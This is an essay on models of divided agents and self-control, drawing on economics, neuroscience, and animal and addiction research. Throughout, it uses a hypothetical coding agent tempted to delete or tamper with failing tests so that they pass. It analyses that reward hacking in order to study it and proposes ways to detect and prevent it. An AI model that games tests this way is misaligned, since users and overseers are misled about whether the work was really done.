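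| Option | *u* | *v* | Net value if tampering is impossible | Net value if tampering is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair | 10 | 2 | 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 | 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 |
| Partial repair | 7 | 4 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 7 − 4.9 = 2.1 |
| Tampering | 0 | 11 | not available | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The agent makes the full repair when it cannot tamper. If tampering is an option, it still doesn't tamper, but it makes only the partial repair because holding out for the full one becomes too hard. With a constant penalty of 1 per unit, it would make the full repair in both cases.

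Fudenberg and Levine later revised their model. Its short-run self cared only about the current period, so its predictions depended too heavily on the exact timing of decisions, and even on adding periods in which nobody did anything. Their *Timing and Self-Control* (2012) gave the short-run self some foresight and let the cost of control depend on how much self-control the person had recently used. Their *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* fitted a rising cost to data on choices involving risk and delay, and could explain most of the data with a short-run self that looks one day ahead. A good fit shows that the model describes people's choices well, but it is not a separate observation of two selves.

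*Self-Control and Consumption-Saving Decisions* (Benhabib and Bisin, 2002) offers a different model, in which keeping a goal active in the mind has a fixed cost. A person restrains an impulse only when the regret from giving in would exceed that cost, so people give in to small temptations and resist large ones. If the fixed cost were 4, the coding agent would skip a tedious comment worth 1 to the planner but refuse a deletion that would lose the planner 10. A competing mental task raises the fixed cost, so this model also predicts that people under memory load will eat more cake, which means the dessert experiment cannot distinguish the two models.

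### The same preferences as a contest

The woman in Gul and Pesendorfer's example has stable preferences, and the mathematics doesn't require a second self. But in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, Bénabou and Pycia derive the same ranking of menus from a struggle between a planner and a doer. The doer cares only about *v*, while the planner gives equal weight to *u* and *v*. Each exerts effort to get its way, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

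With the original numbers for the coding agent, the doer gains 9 − 2 = 7 if the agent tampers, and the planner gains 12 − 9 = 3 if it makes the repair. Each side raises its effort until the expected gain from a little more would only offset the extra effort. Their efforts, 1.47 for the doer and 0.63 for the planner, are proportional to what each stands to gain. The agent therefore has a 70% chance of tampering and a 30% chance of making the repair. Looking ahead, the planner values this menu at 0.3 × 10 = 3, the same value that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives.

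Each agent would give as much as 7 for a lock on the test files. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent always resists temptation, but it wants the lock because resisting lowers its utility. The agent in the contest wants the lock because it will probably fail to resist. This difference matters a great deal to the user, but the agents' choices between menus do not reveal it.

Bénabou and Pycia also show how a cue can change the result without changing the menu. If the cue makes the temptation more vivid and doubles the effect of the doer's effort, the odds of tampering double from 7:3 to 14:3, which raises the probability from 70% to about 82%. Seeing a dessert instead of a photograph of it might have this effect.

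### What choices cannot prove

Watching what the coding agent does after it gets its menu would help distinguish an agent that always resists from one that tampers in seventy of a hundred runs. But the count would not prove that the second agent contains a planner and a doer, because a single process that chose at random with the same odds would produce the same record. Fudenberg and Levine's two selves can't be distinguished from a single maximiser by their choices either, because the two-self problem has the same solutions as the single maximiser's problem.

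Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, extend the point to models in which a person's preferences change over time. With finitely many choices, their model with stable preferences covers all the behaviour that those models generate. In their earlier article, they also note that if someone picks *x* from a menu, no experiment can determine how she would rank being made to take *y* or *z* from that menu. Several rankings, and so several accounts of what happens inside her, fit everything she does.

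This means that a record of choices, however long, cannot establish how many parts an agent has without assumptions about how the parts interact. The agent can still be divided. Embrey objects that standard economic models treat the decision process as a black box, although anyone designing an intervention needs to know how it works. Locking the test files stops the deletion whether or not the coding agent is divided, but having the agent restate its decision before each command to strengthen its planner makes sense only if it has a planner that is too weak to restrain the drive.

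An observer who assumes the wrong number of parts in an agent can also misread what it wants. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, simulated agents with two reward functions. The impulsive one rewarded eating a donut, and the other rewarded drinking a kale smoothie and penalised eating the donut. The agents were also penalised whenever they departed from what the impulsive part preferred. Agents that started in the corner of the grid walked around the donut to reach the kale. In one version they kept well away from the donut, which was a form of self-binding because the distance made it harder to reach later. Agents that started close to the donut ate it.

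Peysakhovich then used a learning program to infer the agents' goals from their routes. When the program modelled each agent as having a single set of goals, it inferred that the agents liked donuts, so an assistant relying on it might have offered them one. When it modelled two parts and correctly represented how they interacted, it inferred that only the impulsive part liked donuts. In one version of the agents, the impulsive part foresaw that the other part would restrain it later, and in the other version it did not. When the program's model wrongly left out this foresight, it inferred the wrong goals even though it included both parts. Peysakhovich could check the inferences because he had built the agents and knew their goals, but an observer of a person or a language model has no known goals to check against.

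Better evidence comes from changing either the supposed planner or the supposed drive while leaving the other alone. Developers could retrain one copy of the coding agent with checks that catch every trick, which should weaken its drive to tamper. They could give another copy a demanding second task, which should burden its planner. They could also ask each copy to judge a case in which another agent deleted failing tests, as a rough measure of what its planner values. If both copies still condemned the deletion, but the retrained copy tampered less and the burdened copy tampered more, then tampering would be varying independently of the agent's judgement of it.

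Researchers can also learn from observing the process itself. Fudenberg and Levine cite imaging studies that link impulsive choices and long-term planning to different areas of the human brain, though the doubts about separate systems described earlier apply to these findings too. In language models, researchers can look for internal activity that corresponds to the pull and test whether altering it changes what the model does.

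A single set of preferences could still describe the coding agent if the value of tampering depended on the agent's training, its workload and the cues in front of it. But each new experiment might require another such adjustment. A model with a planner and a drive would be the better explanation if, once specified, it correctly predicted the results of new experiments.

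## Which part sets the other's goals

The economic models of self-control take each part's goals as given, so they explain which part prevails but not where the planner's goals came from. A planner could win every contest with a drive and still be pursuing goals that another part gave it. Being in charge of an agent can therefore mean deciding what it does next, which is authority, or deciding what it wants, which is goal-setting. In a taxi, for example, the driver decides each turn but the passenger chooses the destination.

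### A hidden part that cannot act

In Wei Dai's toy agent, the conscious part, which corresponds to the planner, does all the acting, while the hidden part sets its goals and rewards or punishes it. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* illustrates this with a number theorist whose hidden part has made him obsessed with mathematics in order to gain status. When his circumstances change, he has a revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that he should go into politics and philanthropy. He doesn't know that his new goals serve the same pursuit of status and power as the old one.

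Dai uses the model to explain some familiar human inconsistencies. The number theorist sincerely denies that he wants status, because the part of him that talks doesn't know about that aim. A politician can honestly want power for the sake of the poor and then lose interest in them once his power is secure. People like pleasure, but many would refuse to have a machine stimulate it in their brains for life. In Dai's model, the hidden part makes them averse to the machine because anyone connected to it would have little chance of sex, status or power. Dai gave the agent these human-like features on purpose, so they are not independent evidence for the model.

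One early reader of Dai's post objected that nothing in a person can decide when to inflict pain. If something could, it would switch pain off whenever pain did it no good, and torture wouldn't hurt. The same reader thought a status-seeking part would be unlikely to instil mathematics as a goal, and suspected that such obsessions come from a general tendency to attend to whatever society encourages, misfiring. Both objections concern how clever the hidden part has to be, since Dai's account requires it to understand society well enough to tell that philanthropy now brings more status than number theory.

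### Whose preferences count

Dai designed the agent to test proposals for having a machine work out what people really want. Dai considers three answers to the question of whose preferences such a machine should extract if it studied the number theorist.

The machine could treat the agent as one individual whose real final goals are the hidden part's values. Mathematics is then only a means to those goals. Dai compares the conscious part to a subroutine. Any mind assigns subgoals to some of its processes. A subgoal looks like a final goal to anyone who examines the process on its own, but nobody would count it among the mind's true preferences. A machine that accepted this answer would help the number theorist become prominent in whatever field was easiest.

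The machine could instead serve only the conscious part, perhaps because only conscious beings matter morally. That part also runs the agent from day to day and might overthrow the hidden part. In Dai's example, the conscious part could program an altruistic AI and start it before the hidden part could delete the conscious part's altruism. The hidden part's power to set goals is therefore limited, because changing those goals later can't undo an irreversible act. But the conscious part's preferences keep changing. The machine would promote number theory if it questioned the man in March, but philanthropy if it questioned him in May, and Dai thinks it wrong for the result to depend on the date.

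The remaining answer is to treat the two parts as separate individuals and compromise between them. Dai attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, whose writings inspired the model, but admits to not really understanding its rationale.

A reader answered the worry about dates by pointing out that people often want something for its own sake even though they came to want it by chance. Romantic partners are the clearest case, and people usually go on wanting them after reflection. This is a good defence of an accidental goal that lasts, but it is weaker for the number theorist, whose next goal may replace the present one before the machine has finished helping him. Another reader thought there was no correct answer and that whoever extracts the preferences has to choose. Dai left the question open.

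### A conscious part that mainly talks

Dai's agent cannot suffer from akrasia, because the part that judges also controls every action. *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (Alexander, 2010) allows for akrasia by giving control of action to the unconscious part. The conscious part still controls speech and works like a public relations agency. It believes in admirable goals such as compassion and honour, so it can profess them without lying, while the unconscious part pursues sex, status and survival.

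In the simplest version of this model, the unconscious part holds both powers and nothing the agent says affects what it does. Alexander objects that other people would soon learn that the agent's word was worthless, and that the conscious part would notice too and stop believing in its own goals. The unconscious part therefore lets the admirable goals win when the benefit outweighs the sacrifice. A man in love with a woman who cares about rainforests may give money to the World Wildlife Fund if he badly wants to win her, the gift is likely to impress her and he can spare the money. He may also give a little to a stranger who asks on behalf of the same charity, to convince himself. When an admirable goal requires more sacrifice than the gain in reputation is worth, the agent doesn't act on it, and the conscious part experiences akrasia.

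Alexander once crossed the street to avoid a beggar, which puzzled him, because either he wanted the man to have his money or he didn't. Under the model, giving would have lost him money and refusing would have weakened his belief in his own compassion, but crossing the street let him keep both. After thinking about it, he thought he probably wouldn't do it again. The conscious part can influence the agent without holding either power, because the rest of the agent needs it to keep believing in the agent's compassion.

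The model predicts that people's stated reasons will match their decisions only loosely. Any theory in which people justify their decisions afterwards predicts the same, so a loose match would not favour this model. One critic argued that evolution could have produced better liars more easily than consciousness. Another pointed out that consciousness also filters out background noise while someone reads, which has little to do with impressing others. Alexander concedes that he cannot predict when the conscious part will openly criticise the rest, as when a nervous flyer says he knows that flying is safe. He also thinks akrasia has at least two other causes. His case rests on introspection and on how much the model would explain, and he reports no test of it.

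### A small part that trains a large one

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes divides the human brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through experience. The rest is the Steering Subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It runs rules set by the genome, such as getting goosebumps when cold.

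The Steering Subsystem's most important work is to send training signals, including reward, to the Learning Subsystem. Innate drives make up this reward. In an example that Byrnes calls oversimplified, squirrels and people have roughly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a person's brainstem rewards high social status, among other things. Besides setting goals, the Steering Subsystem can briefly control behavior itself. In mice, a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a diving bird, connects directly to one that makes the animal run.

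The Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce. Its fixed rules must therefore reward a teenager for becoming popular without representing popularity, a difficulty that Dai's clever hidden part does not face. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the Steering Subsystem, such as crying, goosebumps or reward, from whatever the person is thinking. The fixed rules respond to these predictions and never have to interpret the thought.

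A child's first slice of cake shows how a reward signal can lead to a plan:

1. The child eats the cake. The Steering Subsystem has its own taste circuits, which detect energy-rich food, and it sends a reward signal.
2. The child's cortex was representing the look, the smell and perhaps the name of the cake when the signal arrived. A Thought Assessor strengthens its connections from those neurons, and after some repetition it predicts reward from the thought of cake alone.
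3. A week later, the child happens to think of cake. The Thought Assessor predicts reward, the Steering Subsystem accepts the prediction, and the thought stays in mind. A thought with a bad score would have given way to another.
4. Further thoughts follow, such as walking to the kitchen or asking a parent. Each receives a score, and a plan that scores well persists long enough to move the child's muscles.

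In Byrnes's picture, a thought's score is roughly the sum of what its parts contribute. Suppose eating cake contributes 5 and getting off the sofa contributes −3. The plan scores 2, and the child gets up. If the child is exhausted and getting up contributes −6, the plan scores −1 and the child thinks of something else. Neither sum requires the Steering Subsystem to have a concept of a kitchen.

Byrnes rejects the idea that the Learning Subsystem, which could be called the planner, and the Steering Subsystem, which could be called the drive, are two agents. He compares them to interlocking gears in one machine. The Learning Subsystem cannot keep a thought in mind unless the Steering Subsystem endorses it, and the Steering Subsystem has no explicit goals for the future. Wanting to diet and craving pie each require both subsystems.

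This is also why Byrnes disagrees with Jeff Hawkins, who divides the brain in a similar way. According to Byrnes, Hawkins writes that "we" are an intelligent model in the neocortex, trapped in a body that an ignorant old brain largely controls, and that this model has no goals or values by itself. Byrnes replies that a part without goals could not aspire to anything better, so the ambitions Hawkins admires must depend on the old brain as much as hunger does.

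### What neuroscientists dispute

The claim that most of the brain learns from scratch is contested. In the *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, Byrnes lists supporters including Randall O'Reilly and other computational neuroscientists who model the brain as a network that learns. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, would probably disagree strongly, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Other opponents compare the newborn cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained. If either group is right, some goals or concepts could be innate in the part Byrnes treats as initially blank, and the Steering Subsystem would not be the only source of what people want.

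His division also resembles the triune brain theory, which neuroscientists have discredited. In that theory, a mammalian layer and then a human layer evolved on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes acknowledges the resemblance but drops the evolutionary story. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago.

The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory, because a teacher with many species-specific rules would need many types of cells, but counting cell types doesn't show what the cells do. Songbird research is more relevant because it shows a reward signal that depends on something the animal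 has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. Nobody has yet traced human shame or pride through a Thought Assessor in this way.

### Contraception and dieting

If Byrnes is right, the simple Steering Subsystem sets the goals of a much cleverer system. Contraception is compatible with this, even though people use their intelligence to have sex without the children that sex evolved to produce. Evolution shaped the Steering Subsystem's rules over many generations, but the rewards themselves come from the Steering Subsystem, and they are for sex rather than for having descendants. A couple who use contraception therefore frustrate the evolutionary function of the sex drive but fully satisfy the drive itself, so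 the Steering Subsystem still controls their goals.

The case still shows a weakness in controlling a planner through simple signals. A cleverer planner can get what the signal measures without achieving the signal's purpose, and a fixed rule can't detect the difference. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay about planning and instinct, discusses sex as one such stand-in for reproduction. The writer also likes children and feels some vague moral obligation to have them, and suspects that these motives are further stand-ins, a little more robust than the sex drive but not fundamentally different.

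Dieting seems to be a more direct rebellion, since the planner refuses food while the Steering Subsystem is still signalling hunger. Byrnes would trace the wish to diet to innate drives too. He gives the example of a hunger striker who fasts for freedom. Her wish to eat and her wish for freedom both come from innate drives, he argues, but the wish for freedom has an advantage because she has to think of herself as a person to make a strategic plan about herself. That brings up thoughts of how others would see her, which engage social instincts such as pride. Self-binding therefore tends to favour goals that people are proud of. By the definitions used here, the hunger striker is still a divided agent, because she has settled on the fast and her hunger still drives her to eat.

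This kind of explanation can fit either outcome. If the dieter abstains, researchers can say his social drives were stronger, and if he eats, they can say his hunger was. To avoid this circular reasoning, they would have to measure or alter the social drives separately and check whether his diet changed with them.

In the *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, Byrnes gives more general reasons for tracing every motive to the Steering Subsystem. MuZero, a game-playing AI that learns from reward, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and aggression. Byrnes also accepts Hume's law, which holds that facts about what is cannot by themselves imply what ought to be. A cortex that only learned to predict the world would therefore have no reason to prefer one future to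 another.

These are reasons to think that a learning system needs some source of evaluation before it can have goals, but they do not show that the source keeps its influence over them once they have formed. A game-playing system that trained with reward and then stopped learning would still make the moves it had learned to value. The coding agent is in the same position, since it no longer receives reward while it works on the billing program. In a person, reward keeps changing what the cortex values, so the Steering Subsystem's influence lasts as long as the learning does. A person may also try to change a drive he disowns, though on Byrnes's account the Steering Subsystem would have to endorse that plan too.

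### When forecasts and stored values disagree

Control of behavior can also pass from one system to another without any change in the agent's goals. A rat that presses a lever for food can forecast the result (the model-based method described earlier) or look up a stored value for pressing (the model-free method). Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, propose that the brain does both in parallel and uses whichever estimate is more certain.

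In published experiments, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, either by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. Next, they let the rats press the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn from the test. After moderate training, rats press less for the devalued food, as a forecaster would. After extensive training on one lever and one food, they keep pressing, which suggests that a stored value controls the behavior.

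However, rats that can choose between two actions for two different foods still respond to the devaluation after extensive training. Well-trained rats also respond to it when they enter the tray, the action closest to the food. This evidence is weaker because the effect was statistically significant only when researchers pooled three groups of animals. Brain damage can shift control in either direction. Rats without normal dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum keep forecasting despite long training. Rats with lesions in a part of the prefrontal cortex rely on stored values even after moderate training.

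Daw and colleagues explain the pattern by the errors each method makes. Forecasting gets more out of limited experience, because a single discovery about the food changes the value of every step that leads to it, but each further step of the search adds error. Recalling stored values adds very little error, but those values need more experience to become accurate. Both systems discount old experience because the world may have changed, so neither ever becomes fully certain.

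This can divide a single routine, as some invented figures show. Suppose that after long training the stored values have an uncertainty of 0.020, and forecasts have an uncertainty of 0.010 plus 0.006 for each step of search. Entering the tray needs one step, which gives 0.016, so the rat uses the forecast. Pressing the lever needs two steps, which gives 0.022, so the rat uses the stored value. If the food becomes worthless, the forecast value of entering the tray falls to zero at once, but the stored value of pressing stays high. The rat then presses the lever but has little interest in the tray.

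Simulations by Daw and colleagues, with food worth 1 and no food worth 0, reproduced this division between lever and tray. In 250 runs, the forecasting system began by treating every transition as equally likely, and after 50 rewards it assigned high probability to the real ones. When there were two actions and two foods, the simulated rat spread its experience over more possibilities, which hurts stored values more than forecasts. The simulations were meant to explain the direction of known results rather than to fit exact response rates, and the study included no new animal experiments.

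The usual view is still that the habitual and goal-directed systems compete, but *Hierarchical Action Control* proposes that they also collaborate. It was still unclear how the systems interact when people have to act quickly, so Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, gave 60 people a task that trained habitual sequences of actions and then required actions that either matched the habit or conflicted with it.

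In the 2005 model, neither system sets the agent's goals, because both estimate the same reward. Drummond and Niv write in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, "Neither system is the devil and neither is irrational." The planner can lose control in this model without any temptation, because its estimates have become less reliable than the other system's. Making the planner restate its decision would restore its control only if doing so also made its forecasts more certain.

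### When habit chooses what to plan for

A stored value can attach to a goal as well as to an act. For example, a man leaves work and heads home, as he does every day. He finds a road closed and works out a clever detour. When he reaches his front door, he remembers that he had promised to visit his mother. He had chosen his destination out of habit and planned only the route.

The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris reported in 2015 that people adopt this arrangement spontaneously in a task with a sequence of choices. It saves effort because the planner only has to search for ways to reach one goal, instead of comparing every goal it might pursue. However, the agent can keep pursuing a goal after the reasons for having it no longer apply.

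Experimenters find it hard to tell a habit of choosing a goal from a habit of performing an act. A game can help separate the two. Buttons 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue room, buttons 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one, and every button has the same small chance of leading to a green room. A player presses button 1, lands in the green room by accident and wins a prize. She then has to choose between buttons 3 and 4. If she forecasts correctly, she has no new reason to prefer either, because both are equally likely to lead to the green room. A habit of pressing button 1 doesn't help her choose between them. If players in her position still favour button 3, the prize has probably strengthened the goal of reaching the blue room, and they are using what they know about the buttons to pursue that goal with a different button.

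The coding agent could work like this too. Suppose training gave a high stored value to the goal of making all the tests pass. When the agent sees three failures, it adopts that goal by habit and then reasons carefully about which edits would achieve it. Its written reasoning would show no conflict, because habit set the goal before the planning began. A stronger planner with the same goal would only make the tests pass sooner, so the authority test would detect nothing.

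### Serving a drive without noticing

A planner unknowingly serves a drive when the drive helps determine which goal the planner adopts and the planner's account of that goal leaves the drive out. The agent still does what it judges best, so this is not akrasia. The planner may also reason well about means and tell no lies about its motives. If Dai's number theorist turns down every party to finish a proof, he has complete self-control, and turning them down furthers his hidden pursuit of status.

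Asking him about his motives would not settle the matter, because he would sincerely say that he loves mathematics. A better test is to change the reward and keep his information the same. If his university stopped honouring mathematicians and his interest faded over the following months without his knowing why, status was probably supporting it, although he might also be missing colleagues who had left. Developers can run a cleaner version of this test on the coding agent. They could train one copy with reward for passing tests and another with reward for repairs that human reviewers had checked, give both the same information about the billing program, and compare the goals they pursue.

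A planner can keep a goal after learning where it came from. A father who accepts that evolution explains his love for his children has just as much reason to care for them. The number theorist, too, might learn about his interest in status and decide to continue with mathematics. But he could then ask whether a less admired problem would be a better use of his time, which he had no reason to ask while he believed that only the mathematics attracted him.

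## How a planner loses its hold over repeated choices

A planner that resists a drive nine times out of ten may still lose to it over a month, because what happens on one occasion can affect the next. For example, a man who has decided to stop smoking can get back to a packet a day in at least four ways.

### Four routes back to the packet

In pre-emption, the drive acts before the planner has deliberated. For twenty years the man smoked a cigarette after his coffee. Now finishing a coffee sets off the same sequence of movements, and he lights up before he remembers that he has stopped. This isn't akrasia, because he formed no judgement at the time for the act to contradict. The model by Daw and colleagues would predict pre-emption wherever a stored value is more certain than a forecast.

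A planner can lose its hold gradually through reinforcement. A cue brings on a craving, and a smoker lights a cigarette. The cigarette relieves the craving, and that relief makes the craving stronger when the cue next appears. His planner may correctly judge that any single cigarette does little damage to his lungs. But if it leaves out the effect on next week's craving, it will approve a series of cigarettes that it would have rejected as a whole.

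Rationalisation works through the planner. At a wedding, the craving draws the man's attention to some facts and away from others. He notices that this is a special occasion and remembers that his grandfather smoked until he was ninety. His planner weighs these facts and concludes that one cigarette would be best, so he smokes it. To an observer, he seems to have changed his mind. Two signs suggest that the craving was steering him. The same facts would not have persuaded him at breakfast, and when a friend answers one of his reasons, he finds another for the same conclusion.

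In a cascade, one lapse makes the next more likely. After the wedding the man concludes that he can't stop. He now expects to be smoking by Monday, so refusing a cigarette on Sunday seems pointless. This can happen even if his craving is no stronger than before, because his expectations about himself have changed.

The routes can combine, but they don't all respond to the same remedy. Throwing away the packet works well against pre-emption, because the walk to the shop gives the planner time to deliberate. It works much less well against rationalisation, because a man who has already persuaded himself will walk to the shop anyway.

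### Why the nearer reward wins

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains cascades, and much rationalisation, by the way people value delayed rewards. Monterosso and Ainslie, in *The behavioral economics of will in recovery from addiction*, describe behavioural studies in which rewards lose value in proportion to their delay. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, and the usual formula for it is

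V = A / (1 + *k*D)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and *k* sets how fast the value falls. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, which is steep enough to make the effect easy to see. An agent can have a reward of 50, or wait another 1.2 days for a reward of 100.

| Time until the smaller reward | Value of 50 | Value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 1 day | 25.0 | 31.3 |
| 0.2 days | 41.7 | 41.7 |
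| None | 50.0 | 45.5 |

When both rewards are far off, the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. About five hours before the smaller reward arrives, its preference reverses, although neither reward has changed.

An agent that discounted by a fixed percentage each day would never reverse its preference. If value halved daily, the 100 would be worth 43.5 when the 50 became available, so the agent would take the 50. Ten days earlier, it would also have planned to take the 50, because ten extra days of halving shrink both values by the same factor.

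In Ainslie's formula, a single rule of valuation produces both preferences, without a planner or a drive. At the moment of choice the agent prefers the 50, which would count as a change of mind under the persistence test. Reversals do not prove that people discount in this way, since Gul and Pesendorfer's model can generate the same choices with stable preferences. Ainslie's theory involves a conflict only when the agent also looks at its choices as a series.

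### How a personal rule works, and how it fails

Suppose the same choice recurs every ten days and the agent considers three occurrences together, which Monterosso and Ainslie call choice bundling. Taking the smaller reward every time is worth 50 + 4.5 + 2.4 = 56.9 today, while waiting every time is worth more, at 45.5 + 8.2 + 4.5 = 58.2. But the 50 is still worth more when the agent considers today's choice alone, so the agent has two valuations at the same moment that favour different acts. The valuation of the whole series acts as the planner, and the pull of the near reward acts as a drive.

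Bundling works only if the series is long enough and the choices are close enough together. With only two choices, the smaller reward has the higher value, 54.5 to 53.7. The same is true with three choices twenty days apart, 53.6 to 52.3, because the later rewards are too distant to make up for today's loss. If people discount like this, bundling should help them more with a frequent temptation than with a rare one.

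A personal rule such as "I don't smoke" ties the separate choices together, but it works only while the man expects to keep it. If he is sure he will give in on the later occasions whatever he does now, waiting today is worth 45.5 + 4.5 + 2.4 = 52.4. Giving in today is worth 56.9, so he has no reason to wait. If instead a lapse today would lead to lapses on both later occasions, while restraint today gives him some chance of restraint on both, waiting is worth more only if that chance is above about 79%.

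This threshold explains how a single lapse can do so much harm. A man who is 90% confident that he will keep refusing values waiting at 57.6, so he holds out. If one cigarette lowers his confidence to 70%, he values waiting at only 56.4. He then smokes at the next opportunity, though his craving and his opinion of smoking haven't changed, and that lapse lowers his confidence further. Refusals also reinforce each other, since each one gives him more reason to expect the next.

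A convenient exception is even more attractive than abandoning the rule. If the wedding doesn't count, the man can have 50 now and still expect to wait on the next two occasions, which is worth 50 + 8.2 + 4.5 = 62.7. He therefore has a strong incentive to rationalise exceptions. But if a wedding doesn't count, a colleague's leaving party may not count either. Once he knows that he can produce an exception whenever he wants one, he can no longer use the rule to predict what he will do, and he stops treating the choices as a bundle. An exception he can't arrange for himself, such as his own fiftieth birthday, weakens the rule less. A clear rule such as "no cigarettes" also leaves less room for rationalisation than "not too many".

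Ainslie's theory needs a causal link between the man's choice about smoking on Saturday and his choice on Monday. Without one, he would be confused to count Monday's reward when deciding about Saturday. Memory can provide the link, because on Monday he will remember Saturday and adjust his expectations. If he knew on Saturday that he would forget that day completely, he would gain nothing on Monday by keeping the rule. The theory is therefore testable in principle, because an agent with no memory of its past choices should be unable to keep a rule in this way and should also be immune to cascades.

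Monterosso and Ainslie observe that addiction researchers have widely considered how hyperbolic discounting leads people to give in, but have paid far less attention to the forms of self-control it also predicts. The theory has the merit of explaining both with one assumption. However, the figures above are illustrative and show only that the mechanism could work.

### Trained animals that stopped doing what paid

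A drive can also gain influence over an agent that makes no forecasts about itself. Keller and Marian Breland were psychologists who trained animals for fairs, advertisements and television, and by 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports cases in which trained behavior broke down while the animals were still being rewarded with food.

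In one act, a pig had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and received food after every four or five. At first it worked quickly. Over the following weeks it began to stop on the way, repeatedly dropping each coin, rooting at it with its snout and tossing it in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food for the day. Pig after pig developed the same habit, and making them hungrier only made them root more.

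A raccoon learned to drop one coin into a metal box. When it had to deposit two, it rubbed them together for minutes and dipped them into the box without letting go. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no reward. About a fifth of the chickens trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor. Other chickens had learned to make a toy bat hit a ball. When the Brelands removed the cage that confined them, these chickens chased the ball all over the playing field.

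Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift and summed it up as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." Pigs root for food in the wild, and raccoons rub their prey, perhaps to remove a crayfish's shell. These instinctive ways of getting food had displaced the trained act that produced it. The pig's case differs from the smoker's, whose drive grows because smoking brings relief, in that its rooting increased even though it delayed the food.

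These are trainers' reports, not controlled experiments. The Brelands chose their examples more or less at random from a larger number of failures and gave no counts for most of them. They also could not tell whether a pig foresaw that it would get less food if it rooted. The cases show that an innate act can displace a learned one, but they don't show that a drive overrode a planner.

Experiments on pigeons come closer, because a bird that gave in lost a known amount of food. If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, although pecking gains them nothing. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the original experiment, by Brown and Jenkins, in which 68 of 70 birds pecked the key at some point in 160 trials. Williams and Williams (1969) then changed the setup so that each peck turned off the light and cancelled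 the food for that trial. A bird could get all the food by leaving the key alone. Most of their pigeons pecked less than they otherwise would have, but they kept pecking and lost a significant amount of food. When the experimenters added a second key that didn't affect the food, birds that couldn't stop pecking moved their pecks to it.

One explanation is that the bird's restraint maintained its urge to peck. Food followed the light only on trials when the bird did not peck, so each of these trials renewed the connection between light and food, which prompted more pecking.

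Later experiments found a weaker effect. In one, seven of twelve pigeons never started pecking under this arrangement. In another, six of eight eventually pecked little or not at all, although birds with long training histories took much longer to stop. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, suggest that individual birds differ, and that this partly explains why a 2006 replication found much less pecking than Williams and Williams had.

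A simulated pigeon with two learning systems illustrates how a planner can lose control. The planning system is model-based and learns that pecking cancels the food. The impulsive system is model-free and attaches its stored values to things that predict food, such as the light. A weighted sum of the two systems' values determines how likely the bird is to peck or refrain. In an invented example, the planning system scores pecking at −1 and refraining at 0, while the light's value favors pecking by 0.8. If the impulsive system has 30% of the weight, pecking scores 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.46, which is below refraining's 0, so the bird mostly refrains. With 70% of the weight, pecking scores −0.3 + 0.56 = 0.26, so the bird mostly pecks even though its planning system has learned that pecking cancels the food.

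Changing only the weight given to the impulsive system would be a clean authority test. In simulations by Lesaint and colleagues, the simulated birds behaved like the persistently pecking pigeons of 1969 when that weight was high and like the pigeons of 2006 when it was low. But the researchers tuned the model by hand and aimed only for a rough match with the data. They also assumed that the light's value adds nothing to the score for refraining, which biases the model towards pecking. The simulation is good evidence that an artificial agent can be divided in this way, but much weaker evidence that pigeons are.

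### Whether willpower runs out

Many people think a planner can also lose its hold through exhaustion. On this view, the smoker gives in at night because he has used up his willpower during the day. Psychologists call this idea ego depletion. It holds that every act of self-control draws on a limited resource, so exerting self-control in one task makes a person do worse at the next, even if the two are unrelated. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and three colleagues reported that people who had first resisted chocolates gave up sooner on a frustrating puzzle.

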